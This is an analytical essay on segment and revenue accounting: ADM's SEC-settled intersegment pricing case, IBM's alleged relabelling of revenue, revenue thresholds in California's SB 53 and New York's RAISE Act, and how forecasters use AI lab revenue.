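Internal prices also affect how much profit each segment reports to investors, even when no tax is at stake. Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), an American company that trades and processes crops, lowered the prices that its Nutrition segment paid other segments, in some cases after the sales had been made. This raised Nutrition's profit and lowered the other segments', while ADM's total revenue and profit stayed correct. In a simpler dispute, IBM's shareholders alleged that the company had counted mainframe revenue as revenue from newer products such as cloud computing and AI.

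### Why investors watched Nutrition

ADM's Nutrition segment sells flavors, proteins, pet food and other ingredients. The company's other two segments, Ag Services & Oilseeds and Carbohydrate Solutions, mainly trade, crush and mill crops. Nutrition made up only 8% of ADM's revenue in 2021, but from January 2020 to July 2022 ADM told investors that the segment's operating profit would grow by 15–20% a year.

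Investors pay more for a dollar of profit from food ingredients than from commodities, because they expect ingredient profits to grow faster and fluctuate less. Suppose they value commodity profit at 10 times its annual amount and Nutrition's profit at 20 times. Moving $20 million of annual profit from commodities to Nutrition would then add $200 million to ADM's market value, even though the company earned no more.

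ADM stated in its accounts that it recorded sales between its segments at "amounts approximating market". The American segment rule doesn't require market prices. A company only has to explain how it accounts for such sales, as the SEC (2026) acknowledges in its complaint against Vikram Luthar, a former ADM finance chief. SpaceX, for example, openly launches Starlink's satellites at cost. ADM got into trouble because its prices didn't match its description of them.

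### How ADM moved the profit

The SEC's settled order, *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), covers adjustments in 2019, 2021 and 2022. In September 2019 Young, then ADM's finance chief, was looking for about $5 million for Nutrition. Carbohydrate Solutions gave Nutrition $4.7 million in rebates that the original sales agreement had not provided for, and ended up selling it one product below cost.

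The largest adjustment involved white flake, a soybean product that Nutrition bought from Ag Services and Oilseeds at a price linked to the market price of soybean meal. That price rose sharply in late 2020. The SEC alleges in its complaint against Luthar, then Nutrition's finance chief, that Nutrition had already agreed prices with its customers and could not pass on the increase. The two segments arranged a rebate, paid over the four quarters of 2021, that let Nutrition buy at the August 2020 price.

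According to the complaint, Nutrition first wanted $5–8 million, then raised the amount to $20 million as its expected shortfall grew, and executives looked for a justification afterwards. Luthar allegedly rejected an alternative closer to how ADM treated outside customers because it would have spread the benefit into 2022. The final rebate of $20.7 million raised Nutrition's 2021 profit growth from 17% to 20%, exactly the target. Macciocchi, Nutrition's president, worried that "rebate" sounded like a gift, so he and Luthar called it "risk sharing".

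In 2022 Nutrition received a $2.5 million rebate on past fertilizer sales. It also gained $6.6 million when ADM applied new white flake prices to sales from the first half of the year. The SEC calculates that Nutrition's profit would have grown by 5% without these adjustments, instead of the 7% ADM reported. Both figures were far below the target.

The 5% compares 2022 profit without the adjustments to 2021 profit that still includes the white flake rebate. Without the adjustments in either year, profit grew about 8% in 2022, more than ADM reported. The rebate had raised the 2021 profit against which Nutrition's 2022 growth was measured. A company that moves profit into a segment one year must therefore move a similar amount the next year to avoid lowering the segment's growth rate.

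Executives in the other segments had a reason to go along with this. ADM's bonus and share plans for 2020 and 2021 depended partly on Nutrition's profit growth, even for senior executives in the segments that sold to it, so those executives were unlikely to bargain hard over prices. Macciocchi wrote that the plans made one of them "severely motivated" to help.

Juan Luciano, ADM's chief executive, said in March 2024 that the corrections "did not change the achievement levels under our incentive plans", according to Bloomberg Law's *ADM Incentive Plan Levels Hold Even After Restatements, CEO Says* (2024). The SEC alleges that the 2021 rebate helped Luthar meet one of the goals behind a $130,000 individual bonus. Both could be true if Luciano meant only the company-wide plans.

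### What ADM corrected

In June 2023, the SEC asked ADM for documents about its intersegment sales. On January 21, 2024, ADM announced an internal investigation, withdrew its forecast for Nutrition and put Luthar, its finance chief, on leave. Its shares fell 24% on the next trading day. The drop can't be attributed to the pricing errors alone, because investors had also learned about the withdrawn forecast and Luthar's leave.

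In March 2024 ADM said that some intersegment sales had not been at market prices, but that the corrections were not material to its accounts as a whole. It included the corrections in its new annual report and did not reissue old ones. Bloomberg Law's *Bigger Problems for ADM Lurk Within Small Accounting Error Fix* (2024) calls this a "Little R" revision, which doesn't require a separate announcement. After further discussions with the SEC's staff, ADM formally restated the segment results in November. The table shows the corrections to operating profit in ADM's amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A*.

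| Change in operating profit, $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | −59 | −68 | −31 |
| Ag Services and Oilseeds | +24 | +15 | +1 |
| Carbohydrate Solutions | +35 | +53 | +30 |
| Three segments together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corrections reduced Nutrition's profit by 9% in both 2021 and 2022 and by 7% in 2023. The errors did not change ADM's total profit, but they mattered to investors who paid extra for Nutrition's growth.

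The adjustments that the SEC called fraudulent came to $29.8 million in 2021 and 2022, or 23% of the $127 million that ADM took off Nutrition's profit for those years. The rest, which the SEC's charges do not cover, came from other prices that ADM concluded were not close to market. Ordinary mistakes or weak controls may have distorted Nutrition's results more than the alleged fraud did.

The amended report also corrected ADM's intersegment sales for 2022 from $6.7 billion to $3.1 billion. Much of the difference was sales within a single segment, which ADM had wrongly counted as sales between segments. These classification errors did not affect any segment's profit.

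### How the SEC's case ended

The SEC announced the settlements and sued Luthar on the same day, January 27, 2026.

| Party | Position | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | Company | Settled | $40 million penalty |
| Vince Macciocchi | President of Nutrition | Settled | $529,343, and a three-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company |
| Ray Young | ADM's finance chief until April 2022 | Settled | $650,610 |
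| Vikram Luthar | Nutrition's finance chief, then ADM's | Contested | The SEC seeks fines, repayment of gains and a ban |

ADM, Macciocchi and Young settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The charges against Young are based on negligence, because the SEC found that he should have known the prices were not market prices. The charges against Macciocchi include deliberate or reckless fraud. Most of the money the two men agreed to pay was returned gains with interest. The penalties were $125,000 for Macciocchi and $75,000 for Young.

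The settled order also describes Luthar as leading some of the transactions, but its findings are not binding on him. CFO Dive reports that he denies the SEC's allegations, and Accounting Today's *SEC charges ADM $40M for accounting, disclosure fraud* quotes his lawyer calling them "meritless". ADM said the Justice Department had closed its investigation of the company without criminal charges, according to Reuters' *ADM to pay $40 million in U.S. SEC settlement, avoids criminal charges* (2026).

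### What an outsider could have detected

An outsider could hardly have found the white flake rebate in ADM's accounts. The rebate was 0.4% of the intersegment sales that the two supplying segments reported for 2021. It raised Nutrition's operating margin from 10.0% to 10.3%, in a year when the segment also bought five businesses for about $1.6 billion. An audit didn't help either, because the audited notes to the accounts contained the wrong profits for 2021 and 2022.

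The one useful public clue was the higher price of soybean meal, and an analyst could have asked how Nutrition was still meeting its target despite it. But ADM could have answered that the new businesses or strong demand had made up the difference, and only someone with the internal contracts could have checked.

Profit can also move without any internal sale. Lail, Thomas and Winterbotham (2014) found evidence that managers shift costs from their main segments to "corporate/other", which investors tend to watch less closely. ADM's corporate costs in 2023 were $1.6 billion, almost four times Nutrition's corrected profit of $427 million. Moving $16 million of Nutrition's costs into that category would have raised Nutrition's profit by about 4%. Alphabet's group-level costs, which include AI research, leave similar room for judgement.

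A company can leave costs out of a segment's profit openly and without fraud. ADM excluded $266 million of write-downs on Nutrition's assets from the segment's 2023 profit and disclosed them elsewhere in its accounts. The write-downs were more than eight times the $31 million pricing correction for that year. An investor who read only the segment's profit would have missed that Nutrition had a bad year.

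### IBM's strategic imperatives

IBM called cloud, analytics, mobile, security and social computing its "strategic imperatives." Westfair Online reports that the company used the label to show investors how far it had moved beyond mainframes, the large computers that banks and insurers use to process transactions. The label covered revenue from several segments, much as Microsoft's AI run rate probably does.

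This makes a label such as "cloud revenue" easier to inflate than a segment's results. Every dollar of profit that ADM shifted to Nutrition had to come out of another segment, where somebody might object. But if a company starts counting a mainframe contract as cloud revenue, the segment that sold it reports the same sales as before, and no other segment's results get worse.

In January 2023 a shareholder, the June E. Adams Irrevocable Trust, sued IBM in a federal court in New York, according to Bloomberg Law's *IBM Hit With Shareholder Suit Over Legacy Revenue Claims* (2023). The trust alleged that IBM had reported billions of dollars of mainframe revenue as strategic. According to Current Analysis' *IBM Sued for Misleading Investors on Cloud Revenues* (2023), IBM allegedly counted mainframe licensing agreements with health-care, banking and insurance customers as strategic, and credited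 ordinary consulting revenue to Watson, its AI brand, to make Watson look more successful. The trust also linked the alleged relabelling to executives' bonuses.

These are only allegations. IBM defended its reporting and told AI Business that "a similar complaint has already been voluntarily dismissed" (*IBM Sued for Allegedly Inflating AI, Cloud Revenues*). The trust had filed that complaint in April 2022, and the lead law firm moved to dismiss it, which doesn't show whether the claims were true.

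The SEC began an inquiry into IBM's cloud revenue in 2013 and closed it in 2014 without taking action. This only weakly supports IBM's defence, because the trust's claims concern statements from 2015 onwards.

Some relabelling of this kind could be honest. Suppose a bank signs a $100 million contract with IBM for mainframe software and tools to run a private cloud on the same machines. IBM could defend counting some of the contract as cloud revenue, and the amount would depend on how it divided the price. Counting all $100 million would be much harder to defend if the bank mostly wanted the mainframe software.

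To outsiders, a real change in what customers buy can look the same as a company relabelling its revenue. If total revenue stays at $80 billion while strategic revenue rises from $30 billion to $36 billion, other revenue falls by $6 billion whether customers changed what they bought or the company changed the labels. Costs are a better clue, because serving more cloud customers usually requires more data-centre capacity, while relabelling a mainframe contract doesn't. Similarly, if a company's AI revenue doubles while its models process about the same number of tokens, the company has probably raised prices or widened its definition of AI revenue.

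### Warning signs for an AI figure

The two cases suggest four things to look for. Each of them can also have an honest explanation.

| Warning sign | How it could mislead | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new definition without restated history | Existing sales enter the AI total and look like growth | Old records don't contain enough detail to apply the new definition |
| A measure that disappears when growth slows | Investors don't see the slowdown | The product has merged with another, or a better measure is available |
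| Intersegment sales that grow faster than outside sales | An internal price, rather than customer demand, raises a segment's sales | More divisions are using the model |
| Pay tied to the measure | The people who choose prices or definitions earn more if the figure rises | The board wants managers to concentrate on AI |

The missing history is probably the most informative sign, because a company that reorganizes honestly can usually recalculate at least a year or two of past results, as Microsoft did when it changed its definition of Azure. A missing measure is weaker evidence, since Microsoft's AI revenue kept growing quickly while it published no run rate.

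Fast growth in intersegment sales is a useful warning sign mainly when the segment that management wants to promote is the seller, as an AI laboratory would be if it charged other divisions for its model. Nutrition was the buyer, so its rebates reduced ADM's intersegment sales. ADM originally reported that these sales grew by 29% in 2022, compared with 19% for outside sales, which would have looked suspicious. After ADM removed the misclassified sales, the growth was only 18%. An analyst who noticed the original gap would have been right to distrust ADM's segment note, although the misclassified sales had caused the gap, not Nutrition's rebates.

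## California's $500 million threshold for AI developers

A law with a revenue threshold can avoid having to separate AI sales from other sales by counting everything a company sells. California did this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that an AI model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Its heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer".

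California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that meets two tests. The company must have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

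The revenue test alone would cover about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, according to an estimate cited in *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the bill passed. Hardly any of them train models on this scale. The post argues that a company can also stay outside the law by licensing and customizing someone else's model, because the definition of a developer depends on the computing power that the company itself uses. A reader replied that the law counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's operations. The post's interpretation fits the definition better. Under the reader's interpretation, a bank that did a little fine-tuning might have all 10^26 operations counted as its own and, because of its revenue, face the heaviest duties.

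### What depends on the revenue test

A developer that meets only the computing test still has some duties. The table shows what the revenue test adds.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year |
| New models | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Summarize risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played |
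| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No further duty |
| Employees who report dangers | Don't silence or punish them | Give them an anonymous way to report |
| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

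The last row may matter most because the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. A smaller lab must report a serious incident but apparently faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't, though its employees could still sue over retaliation.

### Affiliates and gross revenue

A developer's affiliates are anyone who controls it, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. The law does not define control. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, reads "affiliate" as "potentially including major investors". Microsoft's stake of about 25% in OpenAI doesn't affect whether OpenAI meets the threshold, because OpenAI's own sales are enough. But Steptoe's reading could determine whether a small lab with one very large investor meets it. A quarter of the shares would not usually amount to control, but the right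 to appoint most of the directors probably would.

The law also doesn't define gross revenue, so it is unclear how to count sales through cloud companies. Suppose an independent lab's models bring in $700 million through cloud companies that keep 30%. If the lab records these sales gross, as Anthropic does, its revenue is $700 million and it is a large frontier developer. If it records them net, as OpenAI did with its Azure sales, its revenue is $490 million, which is below the $500 million threshold.

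The word "gross" may favor the larger figure, or it may only mean revenue before expenses. If the cloud company is the principal, the other $210 million was never the lab's revenue. With a 30% fee, the choice of figure determines whether a lab reaches $500 million when its customers spend between $500 million and about $714 million. Under OpenAI's old arrangement with Microsoft, in which Microsoft kept 80%, customers could have spent $2.5 billion before OpenAI's share reached $500 million.

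Sales between affiliates raise a similar question. If a lab charges its sister company $200 million for a model and the sister company sells products based on it to outsiders for $350 million, their separate revenues add up to $550 million, but combined accounts would show $350 million. The second figure is more sensible, since otherwise a group could exceed the threshold through sales to itself. The law refers only to revenues that the companies "collectively had".

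These questions don't matter for most large technology companies. Microsoft's and Alphabet's revenues are hundreds of times the $500 million threshold, so nobody needs to know how much of the price of an Office subscription is for Copilot. The Digital Markets Act's financial threshold has the same advantage, since Microsoft could not escape it by redefining Azure. But counting the whole company's revenue also produces some odd results, as these invented cases show.

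| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | AI revenue | Revenue counted | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lab, cloud sales recorded gross | $700m | $700m | Yes |
| The same lab, cloud sales recorded net | $490m | $490m | No |
| Small lab controlled by a retailer with $50bn of sales | $0 | $50bn | Yes |
| Independent lab with $2bn from investors and no product yet | $0 | $0 | No |

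The retailer's lab exceeds the threshold because the retailer's grocery revenue counts toward it. If the retailer sold its controlling stake to a group of small investors, the lab could fall below the threshold without changing its model or its staff. The timing is also unclear, because the law doesn't specify whether last year's owner still counts as an affiliate this year.

### How California chose the line

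SB 53 replaced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, with no test based on the developer's revenue.

The first versions of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the increase to $500 million among several changes intended "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The same amendments added the second tier of lighter duties for developers below the revenue threshold.

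If SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have made it a large frontier developer under the earlier $100 million threshold but not under the $500 million one, unless its investors counted as affiliates. Its run rate was already about $1 billion in January 2025, so a test based on the previous calendar year can lag well behind a fast-growing lab's current revenue. By the time the law took effect, Anthropic was above both thresholds, with 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion.

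The amendments also made the threshold harder to change. An earlier draft let the state's attorney general use regulations to change which developers the bill covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only advise the legislature. It must consider whether the term "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers, and favor simple tests that companies can apply before they begin training and that outsiders can check.

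Revenue does fairly well on the first two criteria. Adding up a whole company's sales is simpler than splitting a bundle's revenue among its products, and a company usually knows last year's total before it starts training a new model. The third criterion is harder to meet, because although anyone can look up a listed AI developer's sales, nearly all of those developers are far above $500 million. The companies most likely to be near the threshold are private independent labs, which generally don't have to publish accounts.

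The California Department of Technology has apparently not made a recommendation yet. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until June 1, 2026. The first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's register (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). In August, the register listed no report as filed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

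*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training and after release. If the legislature adopted these recommendations, fewer of a company's duties would depend on whether its revenue passes the $500 million threshold.

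### New York's version

When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act, the bill defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the computing test for large developers with California's test of $500 million in revenue. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

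The first version of New York's act would have treated the hypothetical lab with $2 billion from investors as a large developer if it had spent $100 million of that money on computing. Under the amended act, the lab wouldn't become one until the year after its sales passed $500 million.

New York's law is now very similar to California's. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* notes that New York uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and also reserves its heaviest duties, and the fines, for large developers. Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York counts affiliates' revenue too. The main differences are in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York, against 15 days in California, and New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeated violations. Large developers must also register with New York by January 1, according to EconoTimes'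 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration could help with the problem of private labs, because a company that doesn't register is in effect telling the state that it doesn't meet one of the criteria for a large developer.

### Is revenue the right measure?

The main argument for a revenue threshold is that much of the cost of following these rules doesn't depend on a company's size. If writing a safety plan, assessing risks and reporting to the state cost $5 million a year (an assumed figure), that would be 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 25% for one with $20 million. An exemption for small companies also keeps the law from protecting the largest labs against new competitors. The legislature's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the Assembly committee defends the two tiers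 by arguing that the larger developers have more resources.

However, revenue is a rather poor measure of resources in this industry. AI labs often raise billions of dollars before they sell much, and a lab that can pay for 10^26 operations can probably also pay for a safety plan. A company with $600 million in sales and thin margins might find the rules harder to afford than a well-funded lab with no product.

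Revenue is an even worse measure of risk. As *More on SB 53* points out, a model of a given size doesn't become safer because a startup trained it. The post argues that the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, so it is objecting to the inconsistency rather than calling for wider coverage, but its point about risk holds either way. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones that bill covered. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

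Revenue can be a rough guide to how many people use a model, and more users mean more chances for some harms, such as customers getting help with a cyberattack. However, a lab that gives its model away for anyone to download may have a huge number of users and almost no revenue. Other harms don't require any customers. Thieves can steal a model that has none, and a company can lose control of a model that only its own engineers use. SB 53 requires developers to assess the risks of internal use, but only if their revenue exceeds the threshold.

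I think the revenue threshold is defensible for the more burdensome paperwork but hard to defend for the penalties. A small lab that conceals a dangerous incident has done the same thing as a large one, and a fine can vary with the company's means. The two states' approaches could be combined into a test that covers a developer if either its revenue or its spending on computing is high enough, which would include a well-funded lab with no sales. Spending is also hard to measure, since some labs rent computers and others buy them, but it is more closely tied to how powerful a model is.

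### Laws that count only part of a company's revenue

A legislature that wanted to count only AI revenue could use the United Kingdom's digital services tax as a model. The tax, which took effect in April 2020, is 2% of the revenue that large groups earn from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. A group is liable only if those activities bring in more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from British users, and it pays nothing on the first £25 million.

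Companies therefore have to separate this revenue from everything else they sell. Under the Finance Act 2020, which created the tax, if a payment relates only partly to one of these services, a "just and reasonable" share of it counts. That phrase doesn't specify a method, so for the invented firm with the $40 office bundle, $10,000, $13,000 and $16,000 of monthly AI revenue could all be described as just and reasonable. The tax works well enough because much of the revenue it covers comes from advertisements and sellers' commissions, which companies charge for separately. AI revenue would often be harder to separate.

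A threshold needs less precision than a tax, because it only requires knowing whether revenue is above or below a line, while the tax a company owes changes with every pound it attributes to the service. Even the lowest estimate of what Alphabet's generative AI products earned from cloud customers in early 2026 is far above $500 million a year. Grok's 2025 revenue, however, could fall on either side of that line, depending on how much of X's subscription revenue counts. If the threshold were $500 million in AI revenue, lawyers could have argued about Grok for years. SB 53 avoids that dispute because it also counts X's advertising revenue.

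The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, proposed another approach in its October 2023 draft treaty on Amount A of Pillar One. The treaty would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals based on where their customers are. It would generally apply to groups with revenue above €20 billion and a pre-tax profit of more than 10% of revenue. If a group's profit margin is too low, the rules would still apply to a segment in its published accounts that passes both tests by itself. This prevents a very profitable business from escaping the rules because it is part of a less profitable group.

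In 2020, for example, Amazon's pre-tax profit was about 6% of its $386 billion in sales, while Amazon Web Services made an operating profit of about 30% on sales of $45 billion. Leaving aside the draft's averaging over several years, Amazon would have failed as a group, but its cloud segment would have passed.

Published segments have an advantage over "just and reasonable" division because auditors have already examined the figures and anyone can read them. But a company's internal reports determine its segments, so a rule like this could not have applied to Amazon's cloud business before 2015. If the rule were applied to AI, SpaceX's total would include X's advertising, Microsoft's would include Office subscriptions, and Alphabet would have no AI segment to count. A company near the threshold might also have a new reason to reorganize. The treaty has not taken effect, so no one has seen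 how companies would respond.

### Reporting just under the line

Spain has a simpler revenue threshold, and there is good evidence of how companies respond to it. A special unit of the Spanish tax agency monitors companies that report more than €6 million of revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) compared the number of companies reporting each level of revenue near €6 million with the smooth pattern expected if the threshold had no effect. More companies than expected reported slightly less than €6 million, and fewer reported slightly more.

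These companies could have been turning away customers or hiding sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez think they were mostly hiding sales, partly because reported costs also changed at the line. Companies just below it reported more spending on materials and less on wages, relative to revenue, than those just above, as one would expect if they were also cheating on value-added and payroll taxes. The bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. Closer monitoring is more of a threat there because inspectors can compare a company's records with its customers'.

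The Spanish result is good reason to expect some companies to respond to almost any revenue threshold that brings closer scrutiny, but I doubt we can learn much from it about how strongly AI developers would respond. The Spanish companies were numerous, mostly obscure and often able to leave a sale off the books. Only a few companies train models with 10^26 operations, and investors and journalists follow their revenue closely. When these companies sell through Amazon or Microsoft, that partner also has its own record of every sale. Hiding $50 million would be difficult, and it would be very foolish for a company planning to list its shares.

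AI developers also have less to gain from staying under the threshold. SB 53 brings extra paperwork rather than a tax inspection, and the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. A lab that turned away customers to hold its sales at $500 million instead of $600 million would lose $100 million of revenue to avoid perhaps $5 million of costs. Fast-growing labs may not be near the threshold for long, as Anthropic's jump from 2024 to 2025 shows.

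A lab near the threshold would be more likely to use the discretion that accounting rules allow. The lab with $700 million of cloud sales could renegotiate its contracts so that the cloud companies set the prices and are responsible to customers for the service. It would then have good grounds to record $490 million instead, and it might receive as much cash as before. But it would show investors 30% less revenue, at a time when most labs are trying to raise money based on their growth. For most labs, that would cost far more than complying with SB 53, so a lab controlled by a few patient owners is the most likely to try this.

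If this happened, researchers would have trouble detecting it. The Spanish method needs data on thousands of companies because it depends on the shape of the whole distribution. With five or ten developers, one that reports $490 million may have sold that much AI. A regulator could learn more by asking any developer reporting between about $350 million and $500 million for its cloud contracts and the total its customers paid.

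## Forecasts that use AI revenue

Forecasters extrapolate revenue years ahead, so an error of any size in a lab's revenue can change their results. Under a law like SB 53, by contrast, such an error matters only if it puts the lab on the wrong side of the $500 million threshold.

Forecasters are interested in revenue partly because it shows what buyers will pay for, which a test score doesn't, and partly because it pays for computing power. The Epoch AI article *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* estimates that if AI labs' revenue keeps tripling every year, it will exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Revenue on that scale would make much larger training runs easier to justify.

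The link between AI revenue and spending on models is weaker in a firm that sells other things. Anthropic needs money from customers or investors to train its next model, but Alphabet can fund Gemini from Search advertising, whatever Gemini earns. Alphabet's total cash flow is therefore a better guide to its future spending on models than any AI revenue figure.

### From $30 billion to $105 billion

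The forecast by You and Bye adds the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer's switch from one to the other isn't counted as growth.

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1bn | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5bn | 4.7 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30bn | 7.5 times |
| August 2026 | $105bn | |

The total mixes two accounting methods, since Anthropic counts cloud sales gross and OpenAI counts them net. This has little effect on the growth rate. Reducing Anthropic's figures by 7.7%, the share of its 2025 revenue that went to cloud companies in fees, lowers the growth in the combined run rate between January and August from 3.5 times to 3.4 times.

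Growth may have slowed during 2026. The total was about $55 billion at the end of March, which implies that it was doubling every 3.4 months before then and every 4.3 months afterwards. Both rates are faster than in 2025, when the total doubled in a little over five months. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take these calculations literally.

You and Bye offer two interpretations of the 2026 figures. The growth could be a temporary burst, caused by coding agents becoming good enough for everyday work in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue grew in a similar burst after ChatGPT's launch, from $28 million in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and then slowed to tripling in 2024. Or each new level of ability may open up new uses, in which case revenue could keep growing quickly for as long as the models improve. You and Bye point out that $100 billion is about a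 thousandth of the world economy, so revenue that started there and tripled every year would match today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy.

A trend can fit past revenue almost perfectly and still predict the wrong date. Epoch AI earlier found that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and projected that Anthropic would catch up in August 2026 at about $43 billion. Anthropic instead announced $30 billion in April, when OpenAI's latest figure was $25 billion. That date was within Epoch AI's 90% range of February 2026 to April 2027. But Epoch AI's main stated reason for doubting its projection was that growth might slow, and Anthropic had internally forecast that its revenue would grow fourfold or less in 2026. Anthropic's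 run rate had instead grown about sevenfold by the end of July.

### From revenue to automated coding

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a very simple calculation linking revenue to what AI can do. If leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and their revenue multiplied by 4.1 annually, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this calculation some weight but did not build its model on it, because earlier fast-growing technology industries had all eventually levelled off and it was unclear how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

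The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses revenue for a narrower purpose. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from several dozen tests. The best score was 161 and rising by about 15 points a year.
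2. Fit a curve that relates the ECI to the annualized revenue of the leading model developer. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points.
3. Guess how much revenue that developer will have when the Automated Coder arrives.
4. Read off the ECI score that corresponds to this revenue, and use the rest of the model to estimate when AI will reach it.

The fourth step lets the forecast respond to changes that a plain revenue trend would miss, such as slower construction of data centres or AI systems that speed up research.

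Suppose the leading developer has revenue of $65 billion and the Automated Coder corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion (an invented figure). Revenue then has to grow about 15-fold. If it grows tenfold for every 15 points, that takes 18 points, or 1.2 years at 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow and uses a median of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, the same growth takes 1.5 years.

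The guess in the third step affects the forecast much more than the accounting method does. Raising that guess from $1 trillion to $4 trillion would move the forecast date about nine months later, while counting Anthropic's revenue net instead of gross would move it about two weeks later.

The group acknowledges that the curve leaves out other causes of revenue growth, including profit margins and the share of computing power that serves customers. A lab that moved chips from research to serving customers could earn more this year without a better model, though this might delay its next one. The group allows for these factors only informally, by choosing a growth rate below the recent trend.

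Revenue from a single product might be more informative. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That figure reflects coding ability more closely than a whole company's revenue, which also includes chatbot subscriptions.

Revenue is one of three methods that the group combines. Another extrapolates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and the third, which gets the most weight, extrapolates how much AI speeds up human programmers. All three produced similar dates, which made one of the forecasters somewhat more confident. I find this agreement less reassuring, because the same people guessed the inputs and all three methods use the same model of how computing power and research will grow. The forecasters say they mostly avoided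 looking at the results while choosing their inputs, but admit they may have been biased without realizing it.

Bundling isn't a serious problem for this model while Anthropic or OpenAI is in the lead, since both sell little besides AI. If Google DeepMind took the lead, the model would need a revenue figure that Alphabet doesn't publish.

### How forecasters did in 2025

The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey shows how well people can predict AI revenue one year ahead. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered the survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. One question asked them to predict the combined annualized revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have publicly reported by the end of 2025.

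Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for AI revenue was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. (Another account gives $30.5 billion.) Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, the lowest share for any question in the survey. The same respondents predicted test scores much more accurately. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

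The revenue forecasts were low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. Most of the remaining error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold. General pessimism about AI doesn't explain the low forecasts, since half the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

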